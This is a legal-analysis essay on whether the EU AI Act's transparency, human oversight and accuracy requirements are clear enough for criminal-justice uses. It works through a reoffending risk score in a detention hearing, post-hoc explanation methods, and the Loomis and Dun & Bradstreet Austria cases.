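# Transparency, human oversight and accuracy in the EU AI Act: are the terms clear enough for criminal justice?

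## How the AI Act regulates high-risk systems in policing and the courts

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It sets conditions for putting AI systems on the European market and for using them, and it binds both companies and public bodies, such as police forces and courts. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, published its proposal on 21 April 2021 (the "2021 draft"). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, negotiated changes to the draft and adopted the Act in 2024. They amended it in 2026.

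Obligations under the Act depend on what a system is for and how much harm that use could do. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels of risk. The highest covers nine prohibited practices, such as social scoring and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The second level, high risk, includes most of the systems that matter for criminal justice. High-risk systems are lawful if they meet a set of requirements. The third level carries only disclosure duties. Chatbots, for example, must make clear to people that they are talking to a machine. The fourth level covers most AI, which the Act leaves largely unregulated.

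A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. It may be part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or its purpose may appear in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas that include biometrics, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. Police and court systems qualify through Annex III. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May, the list is exhaustive. An unlisted use stays outside this category until the Commission formally adds it.

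### Roles and requirements

The Act divides responsibility between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, called the "user" in the 2021 draft, uses the system. The affected person, about whom the system produces an output, has hardly any duties or powers. In criminal justice, this is typically a suspect, a defendant or a prisoner. Affected persons can complain to a supervisory authority under Article 85 and ask for an explanation of certain decisions under Article 86.

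The provider must do most of the work, and must do it before anyone uses the system. It must make sure that the system meets the requirements and put it through a conformity assessment, which the provider often carries out itself. This scheme resembles the rules for machines or toys and reflects the Act's origins in product law. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the 2021 draft gives the EU's power to regulate the internal market as the main legal basis.

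Articles 9 to 15 set out the requirements for high-risk systems. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life (Article 9), use suitable data for training and testing (Article 10), write technical documentation (Article 11) and build in automatic logging (Article 12). Article 13 deals with transparency, Article 14 with human oversight, and Article 15 with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

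The AI Act permits high-risk systems on condition that they meet its requirements. The European Commission's draft guidelines stress that high-risk does not mean prohibited, and that the requirements are meant to ensure that a system performs accurately and that somebody assesses and reduces the risks. The memorandum of 2021 went further and called the requirements, among them transparency, human oversight and accuracy, "strictly necessary to mitigate the risks" to fundamental rights and safety. The Commission's *Law Enforcement* page, which gives examples of high-risk uses, describes a significant imbalance of power between police and public and names surveillance, arrest and loss of liberty as possible results. On the Commission's reasoning, such uses become acceptable because the safeguards reduce the risk. If a safeguard has no definite content, the case for permitting the use is weaker.

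### The criminal justice uses in Annex III

Three of the eight areas are relevant to criminal justice: biometrics (point 1), law enforcement (point 6) and administration of justice (point 8). Lawmakers rearranged them considerably between 2021 and 2024.

| Use | 2021 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying people remotely by face or other bodily features | Point 1(a), live and retrospective | Point 1(a), except systems that only confirm a claimed identity |
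| Sorting people by sensitive attributes inferred from biometric data | No entry | Point 1(b) |
| Recognising emotions | Point 6(b), when police use it | Point 1(c), whoever uses it |
| Lie detectors and similar tools | Point 6(b) | Point 6(b) |
| Estimating a person's risk of becoming a victim | Point 6(a) | Point 6(a) |
| Estimating a person's risk of offending or reoffending | Points 6(a) and 6(e) | Point 6(d), unless Article 5(1)(d) prohibits the system |
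| Judging the reliability of evidence | Point 6(d) | Point 6(c) |
| Detecting deepfakes | Point 6(c), when police use it | No separate entry; point 6(c) if the aim is to test evidence |
| Profiling people during detection, investigation or prosecution | Point 6(f) | Point 6(e) |
| Searching large data sets for hidden patterns about people ("crime analytics") | Point 6(g) | Deleted |
| Helping a judge to research and interpret facts and law, and to apply the law to a case | Point 8(a) | Point 8(a), extended to out-of-court dispute resolution |

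The deletion of crime analytics leaves several police tools outside point 6. The European Commission's page about law enforcement excludes a system that reads police reports, descriptions of suspects and socio-demographic indicators and links incidents into series by the same offender. It also excludes maps that predict where burglaries will happen, provided that they do not profile individuals, as well as gunshot detectors, software that enhances images, and tools that match the marks on a bullet to a database. For the courts, the Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page classifies a system that drafts the reasoning of a judgment as high-risk, but not one that transcribes hearings, although the Commission accepts that errors in a transcript may affect fundamental rights.

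Article 6(3), which the European Commission calls the filter, exempts listed systems from high-risk classification if they do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, such as checking whether a probation officer has completed every field of a risk assessment form. A system that profiles people can never use this exemption. In its draft guidelines, the Commission treats human involvement as a requirement for high-risk systems, so adding a human to the process does not by itself exempt a system.

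Articles 13 to 15 therefore do not apply to much police and court technology, so clearer wording in those articles would not help the people whom that technology affects.

### The ban on predicting crime from a profile

Article 5(1)(d) prohibits AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence if the assessment rests solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as behaviour or reliability. The 2021 draft listed such predictions as high-risk but did not ban them. Lawmakers later split the entry, prohibiting one part and leaving the other in Annex III, the list of high-risk uses.

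The word "solely" limits the prohibition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the provision does not ban crime forecasting in general. The provision also expressly exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a criminal activity, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the activity. The European Commission interprets this exemption in its draft guidelines as covering cases where there is already a reasonable suspicion against the person. Its examples of permitted systems are a score that police calculate for young suspects in detention, a tool that helps probation officers prepare parole decisions, and a prison's forecast of reoffending based on criminal records, violence in custody or socio-economic data. In each case, the Commission considers that the arrest or conviction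 provides the necessary facts.

The Commission's reading is open to doubt. The exception in Article 5(1)(d) concerns a person's involvement in a criminal activity, which most naturally means an offence that has already happened or is under way. A reoffending score forecasts a different offence that nobody has yet committed. An arrest for burglary is a verifiable fact about the burglary, but it is at best indirect evidence about what the suspect will do next year. However, the lawmakers kept reoffending scores in point 6(d) of Annex III, and that entry would cover little if Article 5(1)(d) prohibited every such score. The Commission's view is therefore probably the better one, but it is still in draft, and the Court of Justice has the final word on the meaning of EU law.

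### From the 2021 draft to the 2026 amendments

According to europeansources.info, the Council adopted its position on the AI Act on 6 December 2022 and the Parliament its own on 14 June 2023. Negotiators reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023. The Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August. The ban in Article 5(1)(d) has applied since 2 February 2025.

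The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 8 July 2026, the Parliament and the Council signed *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the date to 2 December 2027. According to its recitals, technical standards, guidance and the national supervisory authorities were late. As of December 2026, police forces and courts that use high-risk systems therefore do not yet have to comply with the Act's rules for such systems, although data protection law and the Act's prohibitions already apply.

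Many systems will have longer to comply. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system that is on the market before December 2027 comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Union also clarified that the grace period applies to the type and model, so a provider that has lawfully sold one unit can keep selling others of the same design. A risk assessment tool that one court installs in the autumn of 2027 could therefore spread to other courts and stay outside the requirements until August 2030.

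The amendments did not make the requirements any clearer. They left Articles 13, 14 and 15 and Annex III unchanged from the 2024 text, though a new paragraph in Article 42 repeats an existing rule that some systems that comply with the EU's separate cybersecurity law count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

The amendments weakened the duty to train staff. Article 4 had required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and are expressly not required to guarantee any specific level in any individual. The amendments do not change Article 26, which separately requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training.

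### Ambiguous words and vague words

Critics of the 2021 draft argue that "transparency", "human oversight" and "accuracy" are too unclear to justify the permissions that depend on them. This criticism combines two complaints, that the terms are ambiguous and that they are vague. A term is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings. "Transparent" may mean that the judge who reads a score can interpret it, or that the defendant can find out how it was produced and contest it, and a system can easily be transparent in one sense but not the other. A term is vague if it has one meaning but no clear threshold. Even if everyone agreed that the judge is the person who must understand the score, "sufficiently transparent" would not specify how well. Setting a threshold would fix the vagueness but not the ambiguity, because a provider could meet a strict threshold for the judge while the defendant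 still had no way to understand or contest the score. If the critics are right, the safeguards will protect people in criminal justice only once somebody has settled both the meaning and the threshold of each term for that field.

Point 6(d) of Annex III is ambiguous in a way that no threshold could resolve. It covers systems that assess the risk of offending "not solely on the basis of the profiling of natural persons", and then continues with "or to assess" personality traits or past criminal behaviour. The second half could describe either a further basis on which a prediction must not solely rest or a further high-risk use. The European Commission uses both readings in the same paragraph of its draft guidelines. It first excludes from point 6(d) any system that relies solely on past criminal behaviour, and then treats the items as alternatives, any one of which makes a system high-risk.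 On the first reading, a score that a computer derives only from a criminal record falls outside point 6(d), and Article 5(1)(d) does not mention criminal records either. On the second reading, the same system is high-risk.

The European Commission knowingly chose vague terms for the draft, which makes the vagueness harder to criticise. The same requirements have to fit software that sorts job applications, systems that control a water supply and scores that influence whether someone goes to prison, and no single accuracy figure would suit them all. In its 2021 memorandum, the Commission described the requirements as principle-based and said that technical standards would make them operational later. A vague word in Article 13 or 15 is therefore weak evidence of a flaw in the draft. The important question is whether anyone supplies the missing detail for policing and the courts before the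 systems are in use.

### A running example: a reoffending score in a detention hearing

Suppose the police arrest a 24-year-old man on suspicion of burglary, and a judge must decide whether to hold him in custody until trial. The court has bought a tool from a private company. A clerk enters the charge, the defendant's age, his earlier convictions, his missed court dates and whether he has a job. The tool compares these with the records of past defendants and returns a risk score of seven out of ten, labelled "high". The judge sees the score with the rest of the file and decides whether to hold him.

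The company is the provider and the court is the deployer. The judge is the overseer, who must interpret the score and overrule it if necessary. The defendant is the affected person, who did not choose the tool and may never learn that the court used it.

The tool is probably lawful. European human rights law requires reasonable suspicion before a court can detain a suspect in such a case, so on the Commission's reading the exception in Article 5(1)(d) applies. If Annex III covers the tool, it is a high-risk system, and the company cannot use the filter to avoid that classification because the tool profiles the defendant.

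Point 6(d) of Annex III is the natural entry for a tool that estimates reoffending for criminal courts, but it covers only systems used by law enforcement authorities or on their behalf, and few people would describe a judge as a law enforcement authority. The European Commission's draft guidelines address this by treating courts that act in criminal matters as both judicial and law enforcement authorities for the purposes of Annex III. The Commission reasons that the Act takes its definition of law enforcement authority from the EU's data protection directive for law enforcement, and that the definition should mean the same thing in both laws. The guidelines list such a tool among the examples for point 6(d).

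Point 8(a) is the other provision that could cover the score, since the score arguably helps a judge interpret facts and apply the law on detention to them. It fits less well, though. The European Commission's examples for point 8(a) are systems that draft judgments, handle repetitive cases or select precedents, and none is a risk score. Forecasting what a person will do is also rather different from interpreting the facts of a case.

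Articles 9 to 15 apply in the same way under points 6 and 8, but the registration rules differ. Providers must enter most high-risk systems in an EU database. Under Article 49(4), law enforcement systems under points 1 and 6 are registered in a section closed to the public, but this exception does not cover point 8. Whether the defendant's lawyer can look up the tool may therefore depend on which point the court's purchase falls under.

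## Transparency: who must be able to understand the system

Article 13 of the AI Act contains the transparency requirement for high-risk systems. *COM Proposal 2021-04-21* (2021), the European Commission's draft of the Act, required providers to design these systems so that their operation is "sufficiently transparent to enable users to interpret the system's output" and to use it appropriately. In the running example the user is the court, so Article 13 required the company to give the court an intelligible product but imposed no duty toward the defendant.

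Most of the draft article concerned the instructions for use, which had to be concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to users. They had to state the system's purpose, the accuracy the provider had found in testing, the circumstances that might lower that accuracy or endanger fundamental rights, and the system's performance for the groups of people it would assess.

The final version, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, replaces "users" with "deployers" and keeps the central sentence almost word for word, but its list of instructions is longer. Providers must now name the metrics behind their accuracy figures, describe any technical means the system has of explaining its output, and tell deployers how to collect and read the logs. The final text also weakens one item by requiring performance figures for the relevant groups only "when appropriate", whereas the draft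 required them in every case. The new item on explaining outputs applies only "where applicable", so a provider whose system cannot explain its outputs may have nothing to describe.

Article 13 also requires "an appropriate type and degree of transparency", measured by the duties of providers and deployers in Section 3 of the same chapter. Deployers must, for example, follow the instructions, assign an overseer and monitor the system. The affected person's right to an explanation is in a different chapter, in Article 86. A company could therefore argue that it has complied with Article 13 once the court can use and monitor the score, even if the court cannot explain the score to the man it detains. The wording supports that argument, but it also supports the reply that a judge who cannot explain a result has not really interpreted it.

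In its 2021 draft, the Commission justified transparency by appealing to the rights of suspects and defendants, but Article 13 required transparency only towards the court. In Recital 38, the Commission warned that opaque systems in law enforcement could hamper the right of defence, the right to a fair trial and the presumption of innocence. Recital 47, which explains Article 13, mentions only users as people who should be able to interpret the output.

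### Four meanings of "transparent"

A court could call its risk score transparent in at least four senses:

- **Disclosure:** the court tells people that it uses the score.
- **Documentation:** the company records how it built and tested the tool.
- **An inspectable model:** someone can follow the calculation from the inputs to the result.
- **An explanation of one output:** someone tells the defendant why he received a seven.

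Each of these can exist without the others. A notice on the courthouse wall may disclose that a score is used without describing how it works, and a long technical file may not help anyone understand a particular result. Suppose the tool considers only age and earlier convictions. Everyone starts with one point, each conviction adds one, and being under 25 adds three. A 24-year-old defendant with three convictions therefore scores seven. His lawyer can check this by hand if the company reveals the table of points. If the tool is instead a neural network with millions of parameters, the lawyer could not follow the calculation even if the company published every parameter.

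Computer scientists draw finer distinctions. In *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) call a system interpretable if it is simple enough for a reasonably skilled person to see how the input led to the output, and explainable if it automatically produces something in the form of an explanation. They say a justification gives reasons why a decision is good without describing how the system reached it. For example, a self-driving car could justify stopping for a pedestrian as the safe and lawful action. A defendant who reads "he is high-risk because of his three convictions" cannot tell from that sentence alone whether it describes the calculation or is a justification that somebody composed afterwards.

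Article 13 requires documentation, but it is less clear whether it requires explanations, and specialists disagreed about the draft. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, concluded that the draft arguably contained no duty to explain in the computer-science sense. It required only that the system's functioning and output be interpretable, and left open what this means technically. Gyevnar and colleagues thought the draft did seem to require explanations after a decision, because under Article 14 the overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly with the available "interpretation tools and methods". This disagreement is good evidence that "transparency" is ambiguous as well as vague, because the two groups differ about what kind of transparency is required, not just how much. The final text slightly favours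 Bordt and colleagues' reading, since it mentions explanation only "where applicable".

### What each person at the hearing would need

The right kind of transparency depends on what the reader has to do with it. For the detention hearing, the needs might look like this:

| Reader | Task | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Decide how much weight the score deserves | How many past defendants with a seven reoffended, and over what period; whom the company tested the tool on; what the tool ignores |
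| Defence lawyer | Contest the score | The data that the clerk entered; how much each item counted; the score after a correction |
| Defendant | Understand the decision and instruct the lawyer | The fact that the court used a score; the main reasons for the result, in plain language |
| Auditor | Find errors and discrimination across many cases | Access to run test cases; past scores and outcomes; the technical documentation |
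| Public | Judge whether the court should use the tool at all | The supplier, the purpose, and how well the tool performs overall |

Information that satisfies one of these people can be useless to another. If the clerk entered a missed court date that belongs to a different man with the same name, the lawyer needs to see the entries, because overall accuracy figures will not reveal the mistake. The auditor needs data from many cases, because discrimination against a group is usually not visible in only a few. The auditor can also spend months on the tool, while the lawyer may have only a few hours before the hearing.

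Article 13 directly concerns the judge, who acts for the deployer. Other articles give some help to an auditor who works for a supervisory authority, because they require providers to keep technical documentation for the authorities. Gyevnar and colleagues distinguish "user-empowering" transparency, which helps the deployer, from "compliance-oriented" transparency, which helps show that the provider has followed the law. The defendant and the defence lawyer do not fit easily into either category.

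### What the final Act added for affected persons

The Parliament and the Council added rights and duties that extend transparency to people other than the deployer. They cover notice, explanation and public registration, but each has gaps in criminal cases.

Under Article 26(11), as set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers of Annex III systems that make decisions about people, or help to make them, must inform those people that they are subject to the system. This gives job applicants a clear right. For law enforcement, however, the same paragraph refers to Article 13 of the EU's data protection directive for that field, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016). That article does not mention AI. It requires authorities to publish or provide their contact details, the purposes for which they process personal data, and the rights to complain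 and to request access, correction or erasure. In specific cases they must add details such as the legal basis and, "where necessary, further information". Member states may delay, restrict or omit these additional details to protect an investigation or public security, if this is necessary and proportionate.

A police force could probably meet the basic duty with a general privacy notice on its website. A lawyer could argue that a risk score is the kind of further information a suspect needs, but national law may restrict access to it. The defendant in the running example probably faces the same problem. The Commission reads "law enforcement authorities" to include criminal courts, which makes his score high-risk under point 6(d). If that reading also applies to Article 26(11), he would not receive the notice that a job applicant would.

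According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people have a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision based on a high-risk system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Detention clearly qualifies, and the court must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

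Neither element clearly includes the reasons for the score. The judge could write that the score supported a conclusion he had already drawn from the criminal record. This would describe the role of the system and the main elements of the decision, but the defendant would still not know why he scored seven. One could argue that an explanation without those reasons is not "meaningful", and the Court of Justice may eventually accept this, but the text does not settle the point.

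Article 86 also leaves a gap when one body runs the system and another makes the decision. If the probation service calculates the score and sends it to the judge in a report, the probation service is the deployer, but the judge makes the decision. Article 86 refers to a decision "taken by the deployer", so read literally, it gives the defendant no right to an explanation from anyone. Article 86(2) also allows for exceptions and restrictions in EU or national law.

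A contribution from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, already contains an equivalent right. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the right. This concern is weaker in criminal justice than in, for example, a dispute with a bank. The GDPR does not cover police and criminal courts when they process data for law enforcement purposes, because the separate directive does. Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human relies on a system's output, while the GDPR's provisions on explanation concern decisions taken solely by automated means.

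Registration in the EU database could inform the public and defence lawyers without a request to the court. Both providers and public authorities must make entries. *Annex II*, by the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, reproduces the list of required entries. These include a concise description of the system's inputs and operating logic, the electronic instructions for use, and summaries of the deployer's impact assessments. The instructions are the main document that Article 13 requires. Providers write them for deployers, but the database could make them available to everyone else.

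That route is closed for law enforcement. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 49* page, only the Commission and certain national authorities can access the non-public section. Even there, providers do not have to register the operating logic or the instructions for use, and the police do not have to register summaries of their impact assessments. Secrecy has an obvious justification in some cases, since a suspect who knew how a surveillance system works might evade it. It is harder to see how a defendant could evade a score based on his age and criminal record, but Article 49(4) treats both kinds of system alike.

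### How post-hoc explanations work

The provider of an interpretable model can explain a score by showing the calculation. For a black box, a model too complex to follow, researchers have developed post-hoc explanations, in which a second program examines the model after it has produced a result and generates an account of that result. Bordt and colleagues focus on "local" methods, which describe a single decision rather than the whole model. These methods appeal to companies because the provider can use them without revealing the model.

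One family of methods estimates how much each input influenced the score. LIME, a widely used example, varies the inputs of a case a little (a slightly older defendant, one conviction fewer), records how the score changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula holds only for cases close to the original. SHAP, another common method, takes the difference between the person's score and the average score in a reference population, and assigns each input a share of that difference.

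Counterfactual methods search for a similar case with a different result. They produce statements such as "with one fewer missed court date, he would have scored five". People find these easy to understand, and a defendant could act on some of them.

The simplified points table shows how SHAP's choice of population affects the explanation. Suppose that defendants at this court have one earlier conviction on average and that one in five is under 25. The average score is then 1 + 1 + 0.6 = 2.6. Among defendants under 25, suppose that the average is half a conviction. Everyone in this group receives the three points for age, so the average score is 1 + 0.5 + 3 = 4.5. For the man who scored seven, SHAP gives the following results:

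| Reference population | Average score | Influence of convictions | Influence of age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 2.6 | +2.0 | +2.4 | 7 |
| Defendants under 25 | 4.5 | +2.5 | 0 | 7 |

Age is the main reason for the high score if the company compares him with all defendants, but it disappears from the explanation if the company compares him only with other young defendants. Both calculations are correct, and the tool is the same in each. A company that expected a complaint about age discrimination would have an obvious reason to choose the second comparison. The lawyer could still see the three points for age if the tool were a table of points, but with a black box, the explanation may be all the lawyer gets.

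### Why opposed interests matter

Bordt and colleagues base their argument on this freedom to choose between explanations. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as a company developing a diagnostic tool with the doctors who will use it, from adversarial settings, where the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it want different things. They count bail and sentencing decisions as adversarial. Developers in a cooperative setting can learn something about the model from each of several different explanations, but a provider in an adversarial setting can pick the one that is hardest to contest.

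They claim that a complicated model's decision usually has no single true reason. There are many reasonable ways to measure how much each input to a black box contributed, and no fact about the model makes one of them correct. This differs from a witness lying about why something happened, where a true reason exists. If the claim is right, a judge could not order the company to disclose the "real" explanation, and better auditing of explanations would not help much either.

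They support the claim with experiments on standard data sets. Four explanation methods, applied to the same prediction about one person's income, did not all identify the same input as most important. On a set of German credit records with 20 features per person, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model on these records also worked for a second model. On a medical data set, two kinds of model made the same prediction in 94% of cases, yet SHAP's explanations of the same prediction could differ considerably between them. A company can therefore influence the explanations by choosing the model, before it selects an explanation method.

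The most worrying experiment used breast cancer data. The SHAP explanations for a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those for the same kind of model trained on random labels, which had learned nothing useful. A defendant who received such an explanation could not use it to tell whether the model works.

Bordt and colleagues argue that checking the explanations does not solve the problem. To check whether an explanation matches the model, an examiner must be able to run test cases on the model. An examiner with that access can test directly for discrimination or errors and no longer needs the explanations.

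The experiments show convincingly that providers could manipulate their explanations, but not that any provider of a risk score has done so, and the data came from credit, income and medicine, not from criminal cases. Bordt and colleagues also treat the developer and the user of a system as one "creator" with shared interests, which suits a bank that refuses a loan but needs some adjustment for a court. A judge is supposed to be neutral between the prosecution and the defence, and has good reason to want an honest explanation from the company. The company wants to keep its customer, so its interests differ from the judge's, though less sharply than from the defendant's. The objection is therefore strongest where the defendant has to rely on the company's explanation to contest the score, and weaker for the judge's own understanding, which is what Article 13 is about.

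Bordt and colleagues think much of their criticism would not apply to inherently interpretable models, although they knew of no research that had tested such models where the parties have opposing interests. A reoffending score with five inputs does not obviously need a black box. If the Act clearly required a model that the defence can inspect, the company might just have to sell a table showing the points for each input.

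### The case for flexible wording

Gyevnar and colleagues defend the Act's general approach, arguing that computer scientists often misread its transparency provisions as engineering instructions. The law treats transparency as a means to ends such as accountability and the protection of rights, which call for different kinds of transparency. Article 13 fits this account because it requires that deployers be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The same sentence can require a heat map on a scan for a radiologist and reoffending rates for a judge, both of whom would be badly served by a law that prescribed SHAP values for everyone.

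The Mozilla Foundation's *Navigating Transparency in EU's AI Act* likewise suggests that "sufficiently transparent" could become a standard that fits individual uses of AI. It proposes a test for human supervision, under which the system must give the supervisor enough information about the model and the data to make an independent assessment by ordinary means. This test would be fairly demanding in the detention hearing. A score of seven labelled "high", with no further information, would fail because the judge could not work out from it whether he agrees.

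This defence is persuasive on vagueness, because "sufficiently" is tied to a purpose and a court can ask whether the information serves it. But Gyevnar and colleagues themselves observe that the Act does not specify what is appropriate for different applications, so someone still has to decide this for criminal justice. The defence is much less persuasive on ambiguity. Under Article 13, the explanation can be adapted to the deployer's tasks, but those tasks do not include contesting the score. However flexibly a court reads "appropriate", the article names only deployers as the people who must be able to interpret the output.

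Gyevnar and colleagues also discuss an idea that may help the defendant more. They consider whether introducing AI should leave intact a person's existing right to reasons from a human decision-maker. A judge who orders detention normally has to give reasons, so the defence could argue that, if the judge relied on the score, those reasons must cover the score too. This right would come from criminal procedure, so it would not depend on how Article 13 is interpreted.

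### Trade secrets: *State v. Loomis* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

Even a simple model can be kept secret. If a company refuses to reveal a table of points because competitors could copy it, the defendant is no better off than with a neural network.

The best-known case on this problem is from the US state of Wisconsin, where prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. The ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances* reports that Loomis said he had driven the car only after the shooting. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison, citing a report from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, that rated him a high risk to the community. In a brief to the state's highest court, his lawyer, Rosenberg (2016), argued that the tool's secrecy prevented Loomis from challenging its scientific validity and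 so violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. Rosenberg also objected that COMPAS takes gender into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected these arguments in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It found no violation because the sentencing judge had also relied on independent factors. The court further reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and the criminal record that went into the report. This is at best a partial answer, because a defendant who can see the inputs can correct a conviction wrongly attributed to him but cannot find out whether the tool gives too much weight to his actual convictions.

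The court did attach conditions to the use of COMPAS at sentencing, which Justice Ann Walsh Bradley described as "circumscribing its use" (Urban Milwaukee, *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*). Under the main condition, reproduced in the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), a presentence report that contains a COMPAS assessment must include a written list of the tool's limitations. The court's concerns included possible correlations between the risk factors and race, and the fact that Wisconsin had not tested the software on its own population. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 26 June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*). A list of limitations may make a judge more cautious, but it does not show the judge or the defendant how the tool weighs its inputs.

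The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with secrecy differently in its judgment of 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a civil case under the GDPR. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), gives the facts. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her creditworthiness as insufficient. An Austrian court held that the company had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the GDPR requires. A court in Vienna, which had to enforce that decision, asked the Court of Justice what the company must provide. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, the Vienna court thought she should receive at least the data, the mathematical formula and the specific values in the calculation.

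The Court of Justice instead required an explanation that the customer can understand and use to challenge the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that she can see which of her personal data it used and how. A formula alone is not enough, and neither, as the law firm CMS notes, is a detailed description of every step. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

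That suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation, and Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 of these for each person in the credit data. The judgment gives no rule for choosing among them, but the words "actually applied" limit the company's freedom. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* points out that the duty also covers any discrepancy between the real profiling result and the result the company gave the customer. A plausible explanation of the score would not suffice if the company calculated it another way. It is doubtful whether a post-hoc approximation of a black box describes the procedure actually applied at all.

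The Court held that a company that invokes trade secrecy must give the allegedly protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. By contrast, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence although neither he nor the sentencing judge knew how COMPAS weighed its inputs.

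The judgment does not apply directly to the detention hearing, because it interprets the GDPR. The law enforcement directive's provision on notice has no equivalent of "meaningful information about the logic involved". A defence lawyer could still argue that "clear and meaningful explanations" in Article 86 should have similar content. The Court's emphasis on the ability to challenge a decision would support that argument, since a person in detention has more at stake than a customer who wants a phone contract. The Court's procedure for trade secrets would be awkward to copy, because the court that examined the company's secret would belong to the same institution that bought the tool and relied on its score. A supervisory authority would be more independent, but it could hardly decide before the hearing.

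## Human oversight: what Article 14 asks of the person in charge

Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can watch, understand and overrule them during use. It relies on the transparency requirement in Article 13, because a judge who cannot interpret a risk score has little basis for overruling it. In the running example, the judge is the overseer, and most of Article 14 sets out how the company must equip him for that role.

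The final version, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, has five paragraphs. Paragraph 1 contains the general duty to make effective oversight possible. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. Oversight is therefore a backstop for risks that those requirements don't remove. For example, if the company tested the tool on the wrong population and nobody noticed, the judge may be the last person who can prevent the harm.

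Lawmakers hardly changed these two paragraphs, but they rewrote parts of the others and added a duty for deployers in Article 26(2). The table compares the final text with the European Commission's 2021 draft.

| Provision | 2021 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| 14(3): amount of oversight | No general measure | "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" |
| 14(4): when the five abilities below apply | "as appropriate to the circumstances" | "as appropriate and proportionate" |
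| 14(4)(a): understanding and monitoring | "fully understand the capacities and limitations"; address malfunctions "as soon as possible" | "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations"; no mention of speed |
| 14(4)(b): automation bias | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output | Same |
| 14(4)(c): interpretation | Interpret the output correctly, considering the system's characteristics and the available tools | Same, but with the tools only as an example |
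| 14(4)(d): overruling | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Same |
| 14(4)(e): stopping | Intervene, or use a "stop" button | Same, but the system must halt in a safe state |
| 14(5): biometric identification | Two people must confirm a match | Two qualified people must do so "separately", with an exemption for police and border authorities |
| 26(2): choice of overseer | No such duty | Deployers must assign people with competence, training, authority and support |

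Under paragraph 3, the provider can build an oversight measure into the system or identify one for the deployer to carry out. For example, the provider could program the tool to hide the score until the judge has entered his own estimate, or it could write in the instructions that judges should form a view before looking at the score. In both cases, the provider must choose the measure before it puts the tool on the market.

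### From "fully understand" to "properly understand the relevant"

Nobody could have met the draft's standard literally, since even the developers of a large neural network do not fully understand it. It was also debatable whose understanding counted. The draft referred to the individuals who carry out oversight, but *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021), from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, interpreted the five abilities at technical, socio-technical and governance levels. At the technical level, it took "fully understand" to mean that the system's engineers can accurately describe what the system can and cannot do. The engineers' knowledge helps the judge only if it reaches him.

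The final wording is more realistic. A judge needs to know that the tool ignores a defendant's state of health, but not which programming language the company used. However, the company is the first to decide which limitations are relevant, when it writes the instructions. It might consider it unimportant that it tested the tool on only a handful of women, but this would matter to a judge deciding a woman's case.

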